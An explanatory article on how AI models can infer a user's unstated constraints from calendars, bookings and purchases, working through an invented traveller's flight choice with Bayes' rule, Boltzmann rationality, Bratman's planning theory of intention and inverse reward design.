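# Inferring a user's unstated constraints from calendars, bookings and other records

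## The problem and the basic ideas

Inferring unstated constraints means using what a person has already arranged to work out conditions that a request must meet but that the person did not mention. Human secretaries do this routinely, and AI assistants, which can read a user's calendar, mail and purchases and act for the user, increasingly need to do it too. Most of the theory comes from the philosophy of intention and from reward learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

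An invented user, Lena, tells her assistant, "Book me the cheapest flight to Chicago on Thursday." Her calendar has a one-word entry, "pickup", every Thursday at 17:00. She has paid for a non-refundable hotel room in Denver for Friday night. She has bought gluten-free groceries for months, and she pays monthly for a gym she never visits.

Suppose three flights leave her home city that Thursday, each about two hours long: one at 16:40 for $94, one at 07:15 for $109 and one at 19:30 for $131. An assistant that does exactly what Lena asked buys the 16:40, and she is in the air at 17:00. An assistant that only checks flight times against the calendar rejects the 16:40 because of the overlap and buys the 07:15, so Lena is in Chicago at pickup time.

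A good human secretary would pause at "pickup", which could mean collecting a child from school. In that case only the 19:30 flight works, unless Lena, who will be away that night anyway, has already found someone to stand in. The Denver room is compatible with all three flights, but it suggests that Lena goes on to Denver on Friday, so a cheap return ticket that keeps her in Chicago until Saturday would be a mistake. The groceries hardly matter for a two-hour flight. They would matter if the job included booking dinner, but even then the secretary could not be sure that Lena is the one who eats them. The gym is irrelevant to the trip.

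In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which the user's literal request differs from what they intend. In one, a user asks to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment, but simply silencing the phone may also block emergency contacts. The best model met every hidden requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so the score reflects performance on hard cases. Stronger models have come out since.

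The question is practical now because assistants are getting the kind of access that Lena's has. OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots in September 2026 and has since opened them to ordinary paying subscribers worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, users can connect email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or iCloud and share financial information, and in the US a dot can complete a purchase once the user approves it. Some of these connections are also available to free users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list iCloud mail and calendars for every ChatGPT plan from 27 October and links to financial accounts for free users in the US from 2 October. Meta's agent, Muse, books travel and pays at checkout, according to *Introducing Muse* (2026), and Meta advertises that it will remember friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner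 invitations. That is a milder form of Lena's problem, because the host doesn't have to mention the restrictions again when asking for the invitations. Both companies let users choose what the agent may read.

### Environment state and records

In reinforcement learning, the study of how software can learn to act from numerical feedback, the environment is everything outside the decision-maker (Sutton and Barto's textbook, chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). For an assistant, the environment state is how things stand when it starts work. That includes calendar entries, bookings, purchases and files, as well as facts that nobody wrote down, such as whether a child is waiting for Lena. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe each of their test worlds as a set of apps and objects with their current conditions, plus rules that the assistant is never shown and must work out by exploring.

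A record is a stored trace of an arrangement or action. ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the international standard for records management, defines records more narrowly, as information that a person or organisation creates, receives and maintains as evidence. A card statement fits that definition well, but Lena's "pickup" does not quite fit, because she typed it as a reminder to herself. She knew what it meant, so she had no reason to write more. The UN Archives glossary treats reliability as a matter of both completeness and accuracy, and "pickup" is badly incomplete, even though it may be perfectly accurate.

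One arrangement usually leaves several records. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the desktop of a fictional office manager, including 679 calendar events and 1,812 bank transactions. His trip to Philadelphia left a lodging booking, two card charges, a calendar block, two boarding passes, three emails, some browsing history and a few chat messages.

### Constraints, preferences and reward functions

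A constraint is a condition that rules out an option, however good it is otherwise. A preference is a leaning towards some options that a person will trade against other advantages. If Lena merely dislikes evening flights, she might still take one to save 30 dollars, but no saving on offer makes the 16:40 acceptable if nobody else can collect her child. Constraints like this often come from commitments, which are things a person has settled on doing and expects later plans to fit around. Philosophers study commitments in the planning theory of intention. It can be hard to tell a constraint from a preference using records alone, because a shopper with coeliac disease and a shopper who just likes gluten-free bread may buy the same groceries.

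A reward function expresses these differences by giving each state or outcome a number for how good it is. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) assigns the numbers to whole courses of events rather than single moments. That suits Lena's case, since the trouble with the 07:15 flight only appears ten hours later. Here are her three flights under two reward functions, one that counts only the fare and one that also subtracts 1,000 if she misses the pickup.

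| Thursday flight | Lena at the pickup? | Reward, fare only | Reward, fare and pickup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16:40 | No | −94 | −1,094 |
| 07:15 | No | −109 | −1,109 |
| 19:30 | Yes | −131 | −131 |

The literal assistant maximises the fare-only column and picks the 16:40. Once the pickup counts, the 19:30 scores much higher. A penalty of 1,000 is still only a very strong preference, because a flight that missed the pickup but saved more than 1,000 dollars would score higher. No saving can outweigh a true constraint, so a program can handle one by removing the options that violate it before comparing the rest. People's own constraints are often less absolute than this, and Lena might well ring a neighbour about the pickup if it saved her 5,000 dollars.

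A reward function ranks outcomes, while a policy determines what an agent does. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) give the usual definition of a policy as a mapping from states to actions. "Buy the lowest fare, whatever is in the calendar" is a policy, and so is "buy the lowest fare unless it would make Lena miss something, and in that case ask". If the cheapest flight on a Thursday leaves at 20:00 and Lena would miss nothing by taking it, an agent following either policy would buy it, so an observer couldn't tell which policy the agent was following. People's choices can be ambiguous in the same way. A year of cheap evening flights is consistent with Lena having to be home at 17:00, but also with her caring only about the fare.

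### Choosing well, but not always

To get from what people did to what they want, an assistant needs some assumption about how wants turn into choices. The assumption that people always pick their best option is too strong, since one careless booking would then refute a correct belief about what the person wants. Boltzmann rationality is the usual replacement: people choose better options more often, but not always. In the form that Jeon and colleagues use, the probability that a person picks option c is

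P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r is the reward and the sum in the denominator runs over every option the person could have picked. The number β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, a β of zero gives completely random choice, and as β grows towards infinity the person always takes the best option.

Suppose Lena chooses between two flights that differ only in fare, and β is 0.05 per dollar. She takes the cheaper flight 56% of the time if the fares are 5 dollars apart, 86% if they are 37 dollars apart, and over 99% if they are 100 dollars apart. The model therefore predicts many mistakes that cost her a little money and very few that cost her a lot. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using this formula. It describes a person who settles for "good enough", meaning that their choices come, on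 average, within some margin of the best reward, if we assume nothing else about how they choose. A wider margin means a smaller β.

The formula has two weak points that matter for records. One is that the assistant has to guess which options the person was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, Lena probably made one choice about her gym, when she joined, and has not thought about it since. If the assistant assumes that she chooses between paying and cancelling each month, it will count a dozen payments as a dozen decisions to keep the membership.

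The other weak point is that a fixed β treats every lapse as random noise. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that human errors are often systematic. People favour immediate rewards, for example, and anchor on the first thing they learn. Someone who joins a gym in a burst of good intentions errs in a predictable direction, and more months of payments do not average out the error. Horter and colleagues study people's ratings of chatbot answers. They lower β for an individual judgment if a language model finds it likely to reflect a bias, which gives that judgment less weight. An assistant could in principle treat the gym payments the same way, though it would first have to recognise the bias.

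### Bayes' rule and the "pickup" entry

Boltzmann rationality runs from wants to choices. An assistant needs the reverse direction, from the evidence to what lies behind it, and Bayes' rule provides it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby point out in an entry on the forum LessWrong that the posterior odds can be calculated from the prior odds and this ratio, without knowing the two probabilities separately.

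The assistant is estimating whether Lena has a standing commitment to collect a child at 17:00 on Thursdays. Suppose one user in ten has such a commitment, so the prior odds, before the assistant reads her calendar, are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 20% of people with the commitment keep a weekly entry like Lena's, and that 1% of people without it do, because the entry refers to parcels, dry cleaning or an arrangement that lapsed last year. The likelihood ratio is 20% / 1% = 20. The posterior odds are therefore 20 to 9, and the probability is 20 / (20 + 9), or about 69%.

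All of these inputs are guesses, and changing them changes the answer. If 5% of people with no child to collect keep such an entry, the likelihood ratio falls to 4 and the probability to 31%. If the assistant already knows that Lena has a seven-year-old, the prior odds might be even, and with the original ratio of 20 the same entry brings the probability to 95%. Much of the secretary's advantage over the software probably comes from knowing Lena rather than from any special skill at reading calendars.

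When the evidence is a choice, Boltzmann rationality gives the probabilities. Suppose an assistant is estimating whether Lena cares about fares at all, and she once paid 5 dollars more than she had to. With β at 0.05, she would do this 44% of the time if she cared about fares and 50% of the time if she didn't. The likelihood ratio for caring is 0.88, so the assistant should hardly change its estimate. If she had overpaid by 100 dollars, the ratio would be about 75 to 1 in favour of indifference. Jeon and colleagues apply the same rule to every candidate reward function at once, which is often too much to compute exactly, so researchers approximate.

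A lot of evidence can still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives an example in which hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course might lead Google's assistant to assume that the user loves golf, when the user is there for a son who plays. The photos are strong evidence that the user spends time at golf courses. But a devoted parent is about as likely to have them as a devoted golfer, so they barely help distinguish between those two explanations.

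Likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence multiply if the pieces are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. The records of the Philadelphia trip are not independent, because the booking leads almost automatically to the card charge and the confirmation email. An assistant that multiplied in a ratio for each record would count one trip several times. Lena's calendar displays "pickup" 52 times a year, but she typed it once, so the assistant should apply the factor of 20 only once.

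## Commitments, preferences and habits

If Lena has decided to collect a child every Thursday, she looks for flights that fit around the pickup rather than reconsidering it whenever a cheap one appears. The philosopher Michael Bratman built his planning theory of intention around behaviour like this in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He treats intentions as a separate state of mind, whereas a common rival view treats them as only a combination of desires and beliefs. For Bratman, intentions are also parts of larger plans, which people leave sketchy at first and fill in as the time approaches.

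### What an intention does

Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives an example close to Lena's. He intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he only has to decide how to get from his hotel to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the afternoon limousine before comparing any prices. A cab and a bus would both work after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for those two.

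Plans are useful only if they mostly stay fixed. Someone who reconsidered the Sunday flight at every piece of news would get little else done, and a spouse who meant to meet the plane couldn't rely on it. Some news forces a person to reconsider, such as learning that the plan has become impossible. Other news only gives them a reason to think about reconsidering, such as finding at the theatre that the tickets cost more than expected. Bratman argues that people mostly handle such moments by habit, without deliberating about whether to deliberate, and that a habit of carrying on is reasonable if it serves them well enough in the long run. So a person can reasonably carry out a plan they would have dropped if they had reconsidered it, because reconsidering wouldn't have been worth the trouble.

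The philosopher Donald Davidson gave intentions less weight, comparing a present intention to an interim report on what seems desirable. He saw no general reason to act on an intention if the view behind it turns out to be wrong. An assistant built on that idea would treat the pickup as open to revision whenever an airline changed its fares. Bratman replies that the comparison leaves out the disruption of reopening a plan, since by then the person has usually fitted other plans around it.

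### The filter and the override

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent with limited time to think. One part of the agent looks for ways to complete its existing plans, and another proposes new options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. A compatibility filter checks all these options against existing plans. The agent then deliberates about the options that pass, weighing them against each other. A filter override runs alongside the filter and checks for problems or opportunities important enough to reopen a plan. If an incompatible option triggers the override, the agent deliberates about that option and the plan it conflicts with, and may still keep the plan.

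Suppose for now that Lena really is committed to collecting a child at 17:00. The filter removes the 16:40 flight because it overlaps with the pickup. Bratman and colleagues want the filter to be quick, and they suggest one that rules out only options too close in time and space to something the agent already intends to do. A filter that checked only times would let the 07:15 through, as the simple calendar check did earlier. They would call this filter "leaky" because it lets through an incompatible option. A filter that blocked every flight on a day with a pickup would be "clogged", because it would block compatible options too. If the filter also checks where Lena will be, it removes the 07:15, and the 19:30 is the only flight left.

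The two rejected flights would have saved her 37 and 22 dollars, and the override determines whether savings like these justify reconsidering. Bratman and colleagues did not specify how it should do this. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024) reviews later attempts, starting with a simulation by Pollack and Ringuette in which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Their agent reconsiders when a new hole is worth more than its current target by a fixed margin.

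Both of Lena's savings are well below the $500 margin. But if the 19:30 had only a first-class seat left, at $1,400, the 16:40 would save her $1,306 and trigger the override. The earlier reward function subtracted 1,000 for a missed pickup, so under it the assistant would have bought the 16:40 without asking her. The override only makes the assistant reconsider the plan, and since the plan is Lena's, the assistant should ask her whether to change it.

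Cariani stresses that the override must take less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. The agent will therefore sometimes misjudge which options deserve attention. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever an incompatible option is good enough on some single dimension that the agent can assess with almost no effort. One example is a fare, which appears next to the flight.

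Bratman and colleagues illustrate both kinds of error with an imaginary repair robot, Rosie, which sets out to replace the display tube of a broken terminal. In one version, Rosie finds that someone has simply turned the contrast off, and reconsidering is well worth it. In another, the old tube is repairable. Rosie deliberates at length and chooses the repair, which is slightly better, but it would have done more good by replacing the tube and moving on to the next job. Making the override less sensitive reduces wasted deliberation but increases missed opportunities. For an assistant, much of the drawback of reconsidering is that it interrupts the user. The right setting also depends on how fast things change. In simulations by Kinny and Georgeff, which Cariani also describes, agents that never reconsidered until they had finished a task did better when the environment changed slowly, and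 agents that reconsidered constantly did best when it changed very fast. A weekly school pickup probably changes slowly.

### Telling commitments from other conditions

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, distinguishes intentions from desires by what happens when they conflict. He can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. People seem to recognise this difference. According to Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says*, they treat arranging two activities for the same time as a mistake and apologise to those affected. An assistant makes the same mistake on Lena's behalf if it double-books her without telling her.

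Things other than preferences can also look like commitments in records. One way to tell them apart is to consider what it would take to remove each one.

| Condition | Example for Lena | What lifts it | What the assistant should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | She dislikes evening flights | A large enough advantage | Weigh it against the fare |
| Habit | She usually flies with one airline | Very little; she just does something else | Use it to choose between similar options |
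| Commitment | She has settled on going to Denver on Friday | Her decision to reopen the plan | Drop conflicting options, unless one is good enough to raise with her |
| Physical limit | The drive from school to airport takes an hour | A change in the facts | Check the facts and tell her if the request is impossible |
| Another person's claim | A child expects her at 17:00 | That person's agreement, or a suitable stand-in | Warn her before booking, and leave any rearranging to her |

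A habit may predict what Lena will do as reliably as a commitment does, but she doesn't owe anyone an explanation if she breaks it. If the cheapest flight is with an airline she has never used, the assistant should still book it, because she asked for the cheapest.

In Bratman's theory, a person's plans have to be possible given what that person believes about the world, including its physical limits. A mistaken belief about the drive to the airport can therefore make a workable plan look impossible. Lena isn't an authority on such facts just because the trip is hers, so the assistant should look up the driving time rather than infer it from her past behavior.

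Lena can't release herself from other people's claims on her as she can from a private commitment. If she had planned to spend Thursday evening painting her kitchen, she could just change her mind. She can't drop the pickup that way, because the child will be waiting whatever she decides. Bratman points out that people make arrangements with those they expect to stick to their plans, so an unreliable assistant would also damage Lena's reputation. If the assistant overrides the pickup by considering only her savings, it ignores that damage and the harm to the child. Even a saving of 5,000 dollars would be a reason to ring the neighbour first, and the 16:40 becomes acceptable only if the neighbour agrees.

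The conditions can also overlap. The pickup is Lena's commitment and the child's claim on her, and once she boards the 16:40 it is physically impossible as well.

### Holds, unwanted bookings and dead entries

Suppose Lena's calendar also has "HOLD dentist?" at 18:15 on Thursday, which would make the 19:30 flight very tight. She has probably decided to keep the time free until the dentist confirms, and to go if that happens. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, observes that people who say flatly that they will do something rarely mean that they will do it no matter what. The hold is unusual mainly because its condition is visible. An assistant should respect it when booking something equally movable, such as a haircut, but should need much less reason to override it than to override a confirmed appointment. The assistant could also look for a message from the dentist, which might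 turn the hold into an ordinary commitment or remove it.

Two calendar holds for the same hour needn't be a mistake. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the machines are linked so that no one can hit both targets. Hitting either target earns a reward, so it is reasonable to try for both, even though the player can't intend to hit both. Someone who reserves refundable hotel rooms in two cities for the same night may be hedging in the same way. If so, an assistant that treated each reservation as a commitment would wrongly see a contradiction.

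Lena may no longer want to go to Denver, where she has a non-refundable room. Standard economics textbooks advise ignoring what she paid, because the money is gone whether she goes or stays. If she lets the payment influence her, she is honouring a sunk cost. *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (Doody, 2020) gives a test for this. You honour a sunk cost if you use an opera ticket you paid for when, all else being equal, you would have stayed at home had you found the ticket lying around. If Lena would skip Denver had someone given her the room, the payment is no reason to route her through Denver. This is a serious objection to using bookings as constraints, since a booking often records only money already spent.

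Bratman (2017) gives a partial reply in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, which describes a "snowball effect": the first steps of a plan, such as buying a non-refundable plane ticket, create new reasons to finish it. Lena's room similarly makes a night in Denver cheaper from now on than a night in any other hotel, which bears on the choice she still has to make. Doody agrees that such cases are different, since someone who happily uses a $100 ticket but would have refused to pay $1,000 at the door is not honouring a sunk cost.

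The rest of the reply depends on the stability of plans. As long as nothing has called the Denver trip into question, Lena can reasonably carry on with it without rechecking whether she still wants to go, and an assistant can reasonably plan around it. This reasoning doesn't depend on the money already spent. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) similarly suggests that sticking with a past decision can create stability.

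But neither part of the reply helps much once Lena plainly no longer wants to go. Bratman holds that a person should normally reconsider a plan when she can see that dropping it would be better, even counting the trouble of rethinking it. From then on, the assistant should consider the room only when comparing prices and stop arranging her weekend around it. Doody thinks that going anyway can still be reasonable, because people care about being able to tell a flattering and believable story about their own choices. If Lena cares about that, she can say so, but the assistant shouldn't assume it.

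A recurring entry that nobody attends is easier to interpret. Lena's calendar might show a "project sync" every Thursday at 15:00 that she and everyone else stopped joining in the spring. On Bratman's account, an intention normally controls what a person does when its time comes, so after twenty Thursdays with no attendees, probably nobody still intends to join. The entry remains because ignoring it is easier than deciding to delete it. The assistant should disregard it when choosing flights but leave it on the calendar, since other people may share it. Lena's gym membership may also have begun with a firm intention that later lapsed. Doody notes that people often join a gym to make their future selves exercise, whether or not they feel like it.

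### Evidence for a commitment

In the 1988 design, the filter can consult the agent's intentions directly because the agent stores them. Lena's assistant has only her records, so it has to infer what she intends. People also have to infer one another's intentions. Malle and Knobe (2001) describe a woman who begins to wonder, as the days pass, whether a man only wishes to propose to her or has decided to.

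A purchase is limited evidence of what the buyer intends. Doody contrasts two buyers of the same opera ticket. One finds opera boring but hopes to acquire a taste for it, and buys the ticket to make sure of going. The other wants the option of going and will decide on the night. Doody calls the first purchase "binding" and the second "betting", but the two would leave identical card payments. The Prindle Institute (2022) points out that showing a friend your ticket can convince them that you will attend, if they know that you tend to honour sunk costs. This tendency, which economists call a fallacy, therefore makes a person's bookings better evidence of what they will do, but not of what they would enjoy.

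A filter suits commitments that the assistant knows about. When the assistant has only evidence of a commitment, it has to weigh how likely the commitment is and how much harm breaking it would do. It can't treat breaking a possible commitment as infinitely bad, because then even a one-in-a-million chance that a calendar entry was genuine would rule out every conflicting flight. A calendar full of old reminders would leave no flights to book.

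In the earlier example, the probability that "pickup" meant a standing commitment to collect a child was 69%. Suppose that missing it would be as bad for Lena as losing 1,000 dollars. Leaving aside the option of asking her, buying the 16:40 instead of the 19:30 saves 37 dollars but carries an expected loss of 690 dollars. The 19:30 is better as long as the probability is above 3.7%, so the choice would be the same at the 31% that came from less favourable assumptions. If the entry were for an exercise class that Lena would pay 10 dollars not to miss, the 16:40 would be better even if the assistant were certain she planned to go. Once Lena confirms that she collects her daughter on Thursdays, the assistant can stop estimating and put the pickup in the filter.

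### The four-premise argument

The case for inferring unstated constraints from records rests on four premises:

1. People arrange things largely as they want them.
2. Records show those arrangements accurately.
3. People still want what they arranged.
4. They would want an assistant to act on this unprompted.

If all four premises are true, an assistant that finds a conflict between a request and the user's records should take the conflict into account, even if the user never mentioned it. But the conclusion can be unreliable even when each premise is fairly reliable. If each premise held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times in three.

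The first premise fails when someone else made the arrangement or when nobody chose it. Lena's employer may have picked her hotel, and she may keep her gym membership only out of inertia. The inference can still hold in such cases, since a school sets its own closing time and Lena has to be there by then. The second premise fails when a record is wrong or too brief to interpret, as "pickup" is. It also fails when a commitment was never written down, so an assistant that relied only on the records would miss a promise Lena made over the phone.

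The third premise fails when people change their minds without updating their records, as Lena would if she decided against Denver but didn't cancel the room. The fourth can fail even when the assistant has read everything correctly. Lena may have asked her sister to do the pickup this week, in which case she does want the cheapest flight, as she said. She may also want the assistant to ask before spending an extra 37 dollars, or she may not have expected it to use her family calendar to book a flight.

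## What a request leaves out: inverse reward design

Lena asked for the cheapest flight and did not mention the pickup. Her omission may not mean she is willing to miss it, even though she could easily have typed a few more words. Inverse reward design (IRD) is a method for working out how much to infer from such an omission. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed it for robots in *Inverse Reward Design*. It treats a written objective as evidence about what its author wants, not as a definition of it. The author wrote the objective with certain situations in mind, and it may be a poor guide in others.

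In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt. She writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. She never thinks about lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that maximises the function may drive straight through it. Her function is a proxy reward, a substitute for the true reward she would endorse if she thought of everything. The maps she tested had no lava, so a function that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour there. A robot with a record of those maps should therefore treat both functions as possible true rewards.

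### From the proxy back to the true reward

IRD first models how Alice chooses a proxy. It uses the Boltzmann formula again, but the options are now the reward functions she could have written:

P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β × V(proxy)) / Z

V(proxy) is the true reward the robot would earn on average if it followed that proxy in the training setting, the situations Alice designed the proxy for. Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over every proxy she could have written, and β again measures her reliability. The probability of a proxy therefore grows exponentially with the true value of the behavior it produces in training. The formula leaves out the proxy's effects in other settings because Alice wasn't thinking about them.

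Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × V(proxy)) / Z(true reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program can't leave out Z, because Z differs from one candidate to the next. Suppose a candidate adds 100 to the value of everything the robot could do. Alice's proxy then scores very high, but so does every other proxy, and dividing by Z cancels the extra 100.

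Z is very hard to compute because there may be infinitely many proxies, and for each one the program has to solve a planning problem to find out what the robot would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies and adds up only those terms. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over possible courses of action, which turns the task into inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring a reward function from demonstrations. The program works out how the robot would behave in training under Alice's proxy, treats this behavior as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and looks for reward functions that would explain the demonstrations. β is larger when Alice is assumed to be a more reliable designer.

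### What Lena's silence reveals

Lena's case is small enough to work out exactly. Suppose she could have typed either "the cheapest" or "the cheapest after six". The assistant compares two of the earlier reward functions, one that counts only the fare and one that also subtracts 1,000 if she misses the pickup.

Suppose also that she usually takes an evening flight to Chicago, and that she pictured three as she typed, all leaving after the pickup and costing $118, $131 and $145. "The cheapest" would get her the $118 flight, which is worth −118 under both reward functions. "The cheapest after six" would get her the same flight, so she had no reason to type the extra words. Each request has a probability of 50% whether or not she minds missing the pickup, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The assistant's estimate of the probability that a child expects her stays at 69%, the figure it got from her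 calendar.

So her silence is evidence of neither indifference nor concern. IRD identifies the points a request gives no information about, and the assistant needs other evidence to settle them. Her calendar is one source. Another is the current state of her affairs more generally, which the algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) uses.

The answer changes if Lena had the real Thursday list in front of her, with the 16:40 at $94 and the 19:30 at $131. If she cares only about the fare, and β is 0.05 per dollar as before, she types "the cheapest" 86% of the time. If she minds missing the pickup, the formula puts the probability of her typing it at less than one in a hundred billion billion. That is far too low, because people sometimes forget things that matter a great deal to them. If 2% of people in her position would forget, the likelihood ratio is about 43 in favour of her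 not minding, perhaps because someone else is collecting the child. The probability that she minds then falls from 69% to about 5%, which is still slightly above the 3.7% at which the 19:30 stops being the better buy.

The estimate therefore depends on which flights Lena had in mind. Alice's employer can keep a list of the maps she tested, but there is no such record of the flights Lena pictured. If the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that Lena had seen the Thursday flights and an 80% chance that she pictured only evening ones, its estimate falls from 69% to 61%. The assistant could improve this estimate by checking whether she had just been looking at search results.

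The ratio of 1 may also be wrong, because people often use a request to describe what they generally want as well as to pick out one option, and leaving something out may then suggest that it matters less. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) tested a model of this kind on flight bookings. In the game it used, one player received a set of preferences and had to convey them to a partner by describing the best of three flights. The model treats each message as having two possible purposes, getting the right flight now and describing the preferences for later use. After reading the messages, it picked the best of three new flights 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that considered only which flight the speaker meant and about 33% for guessing.

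Speakers in the game tended to mention the features they felt most strongly about. If Lena spoke in the same way, her not mentioning the pickup would be some evidence that it matters less to her. But the players had their preferences written in front of them, so leaving one out was probably a choice. Lena may just not have thought about 17:00 while looking for a flight.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid of grass, dirt, lava and target squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a robot using IRD with one that maximised the proxy, measuring the share of runs in which each entered lava.

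In the two easier versions, the robot had direct indicators of terrain. One had an indicator for lava, but the training maps contained no lava, so the weight on that indicator did not affect behavior in training. The other had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The training maps gave no evidence of which sensor Alice cared about, so the IRD robot headed for a target on which both agreed.

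Lena's request could go wrong in the second way too. On the flights she pictured, the lowest fare was probably also the lowest total cost. If a budget airline now offers a $90 fare and charges $60 for a bag, the flight with the lowest fare may not have the lowest total cost, and "cheapest" could mean either. An assistant that copied the IRD robot would look for a flight with both a low fare and a low total cost.

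The two harder versions had no lava indicator. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, and their typical values depended on the terrain. In one version, Alice's proxy came from fitting a simple formula to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. Many formulas fit those examples about equally well but gave lava different rewards, which led the robot to avoid it. In the other version, a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, and the proxy based its rewards on those labels.

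The robot using IRD entered lava less often than the literal robot in all these settings. The results were much the same with raw numbers as in the easier versions. The classifier version was harder for every method because the classifier could label a lava square as the target before the robot had evaluated it. An assistant that sorts calendar entries into "meeting", "travel" and "other" before reasoning about them could lose "pickup" in the same way.

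The experiment used small artificial worlds and had no human designers. It shows that the inference can work if the program knows the training setting and has a suitable list of candidate rewards. An assistant working for Lena may lack either or both.

### Planning for the worst case

The inference leaves many possible reward functions, and the robot still has to choose a route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of these functions, score each route by the lowest reward it gets under any of them, and choose the route with the highest score. Maximising the average reward instead would amount to planning with a single averaged reward function. If as many of the candidates reward lava as penalise it, the average reward for lava is close to zero and the robot drives through it.

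This only makes sense with a common reference point. Here are two of Lena's flights under the fare-only function and under two ways of writing the function that includes the pickup.

| Flight | Fare only | Fare, minus 1,000 if she misses the pickup | Fare, plus 1,000 if she makes the pickup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16:40 | −94 | −1,094 | −94 |
| 19:30 | −131 | −131 | 869 |

The last two columns describe the same wants, since the 19:30 scores 963 more than the 16:40 in both. They differ only in the choice of zero point, which is arbitrary, but that changes what the assistant buys if it picks the option with the better worst case. If it compares the fare-only column with the penalty column, the worst case is −1,094 for the 16:40 and −131 for the 19:30, so it buys the 19:30. If it compares the fare-only column with the bonus column, the worst cases are −94 and −131, so it buys the 16:40.

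The remedy is to measure each reward function from the same outcome, such as the $118 evening flight that Lena pictured. Relative to that flight, the 19:30 is worth −13 in every column. The 16:40 is worth 24 if only the fare counts and −976 if the pickup counts. These values are the same however the function is written, so the assistant buys the 19:30 either way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the robot's starting position, its typical behavior in training, and the other available routes as reference points. The advantage of the starting position is that a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is, as an assistant would if it booked nothing. Typical training behavior worked best, though they suspect this was because their training and test maps were so similar. They also found it safer to look for the worst case at each step than once for the whole route, because a sampled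 reward function then only has to be right about lava, rather than capture the worst of every kind of terrain.

Worst-case planning gives little weight to probabilities. Suppose an old calendar entry has a 1% chance of being a real commitment. If the assistant samples 100 reward functions, there is about a 63% chance that the entry counts as a commitment in at least one of them, and the assistant will then give up a large saving to protect it. Worst-case planning therefore makes most sense when the assistant has only the request to go on and a mistake would be very serious.

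### Asking about options she wouldn't choose

A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. If a small airport near the school began offering a cheap 19:00 flight to Chicago, an assistant that plans for the worst case might keep rejecting it because Lena had never expressed a view on that airport. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect that the robot will have to ask its designer follow-up questions.

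Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, worked out how to choose the questions. In their example, a user also named Alice is setting up a flight-shopping assistant. She prefers cheaper flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first attempt counts only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight. She adds a penalty for stops, and the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she stops there. But she forgot to add a penalty for overnight flights, and the assistant buys one from the next list.

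Plain IRD would leave the assistant unsure about overnight flights, with no way to resolve the doubt. Alice's finished proxy shows only that the $7 flight was the best on the first list. With Active IRD, the assistant offers her two reward functions, one of which would pick the $6 overnight flight from that list and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but her choice of the second shows that she will pay extra to avoid flying overnight. Active IRD selects the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. It can also ask her to set the weight on one or two features while it holds the others fixed.

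In simulations, as few as five small, randomly chosen questions led to better decisions in new situations than full IRD did, and well-chosen questions did better still. The test was favourable because Mindermann and colleagues simulated people's answers with the same formula that the program used to interpret them. Each experiment ran to 20 questions, far more than Lena would tolerate for one flight. Mindermann and colleagues consider the method excessive for one-off choices and used flights mainly as an illustration. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2023 follow-up, combines such questions with cautious planning.

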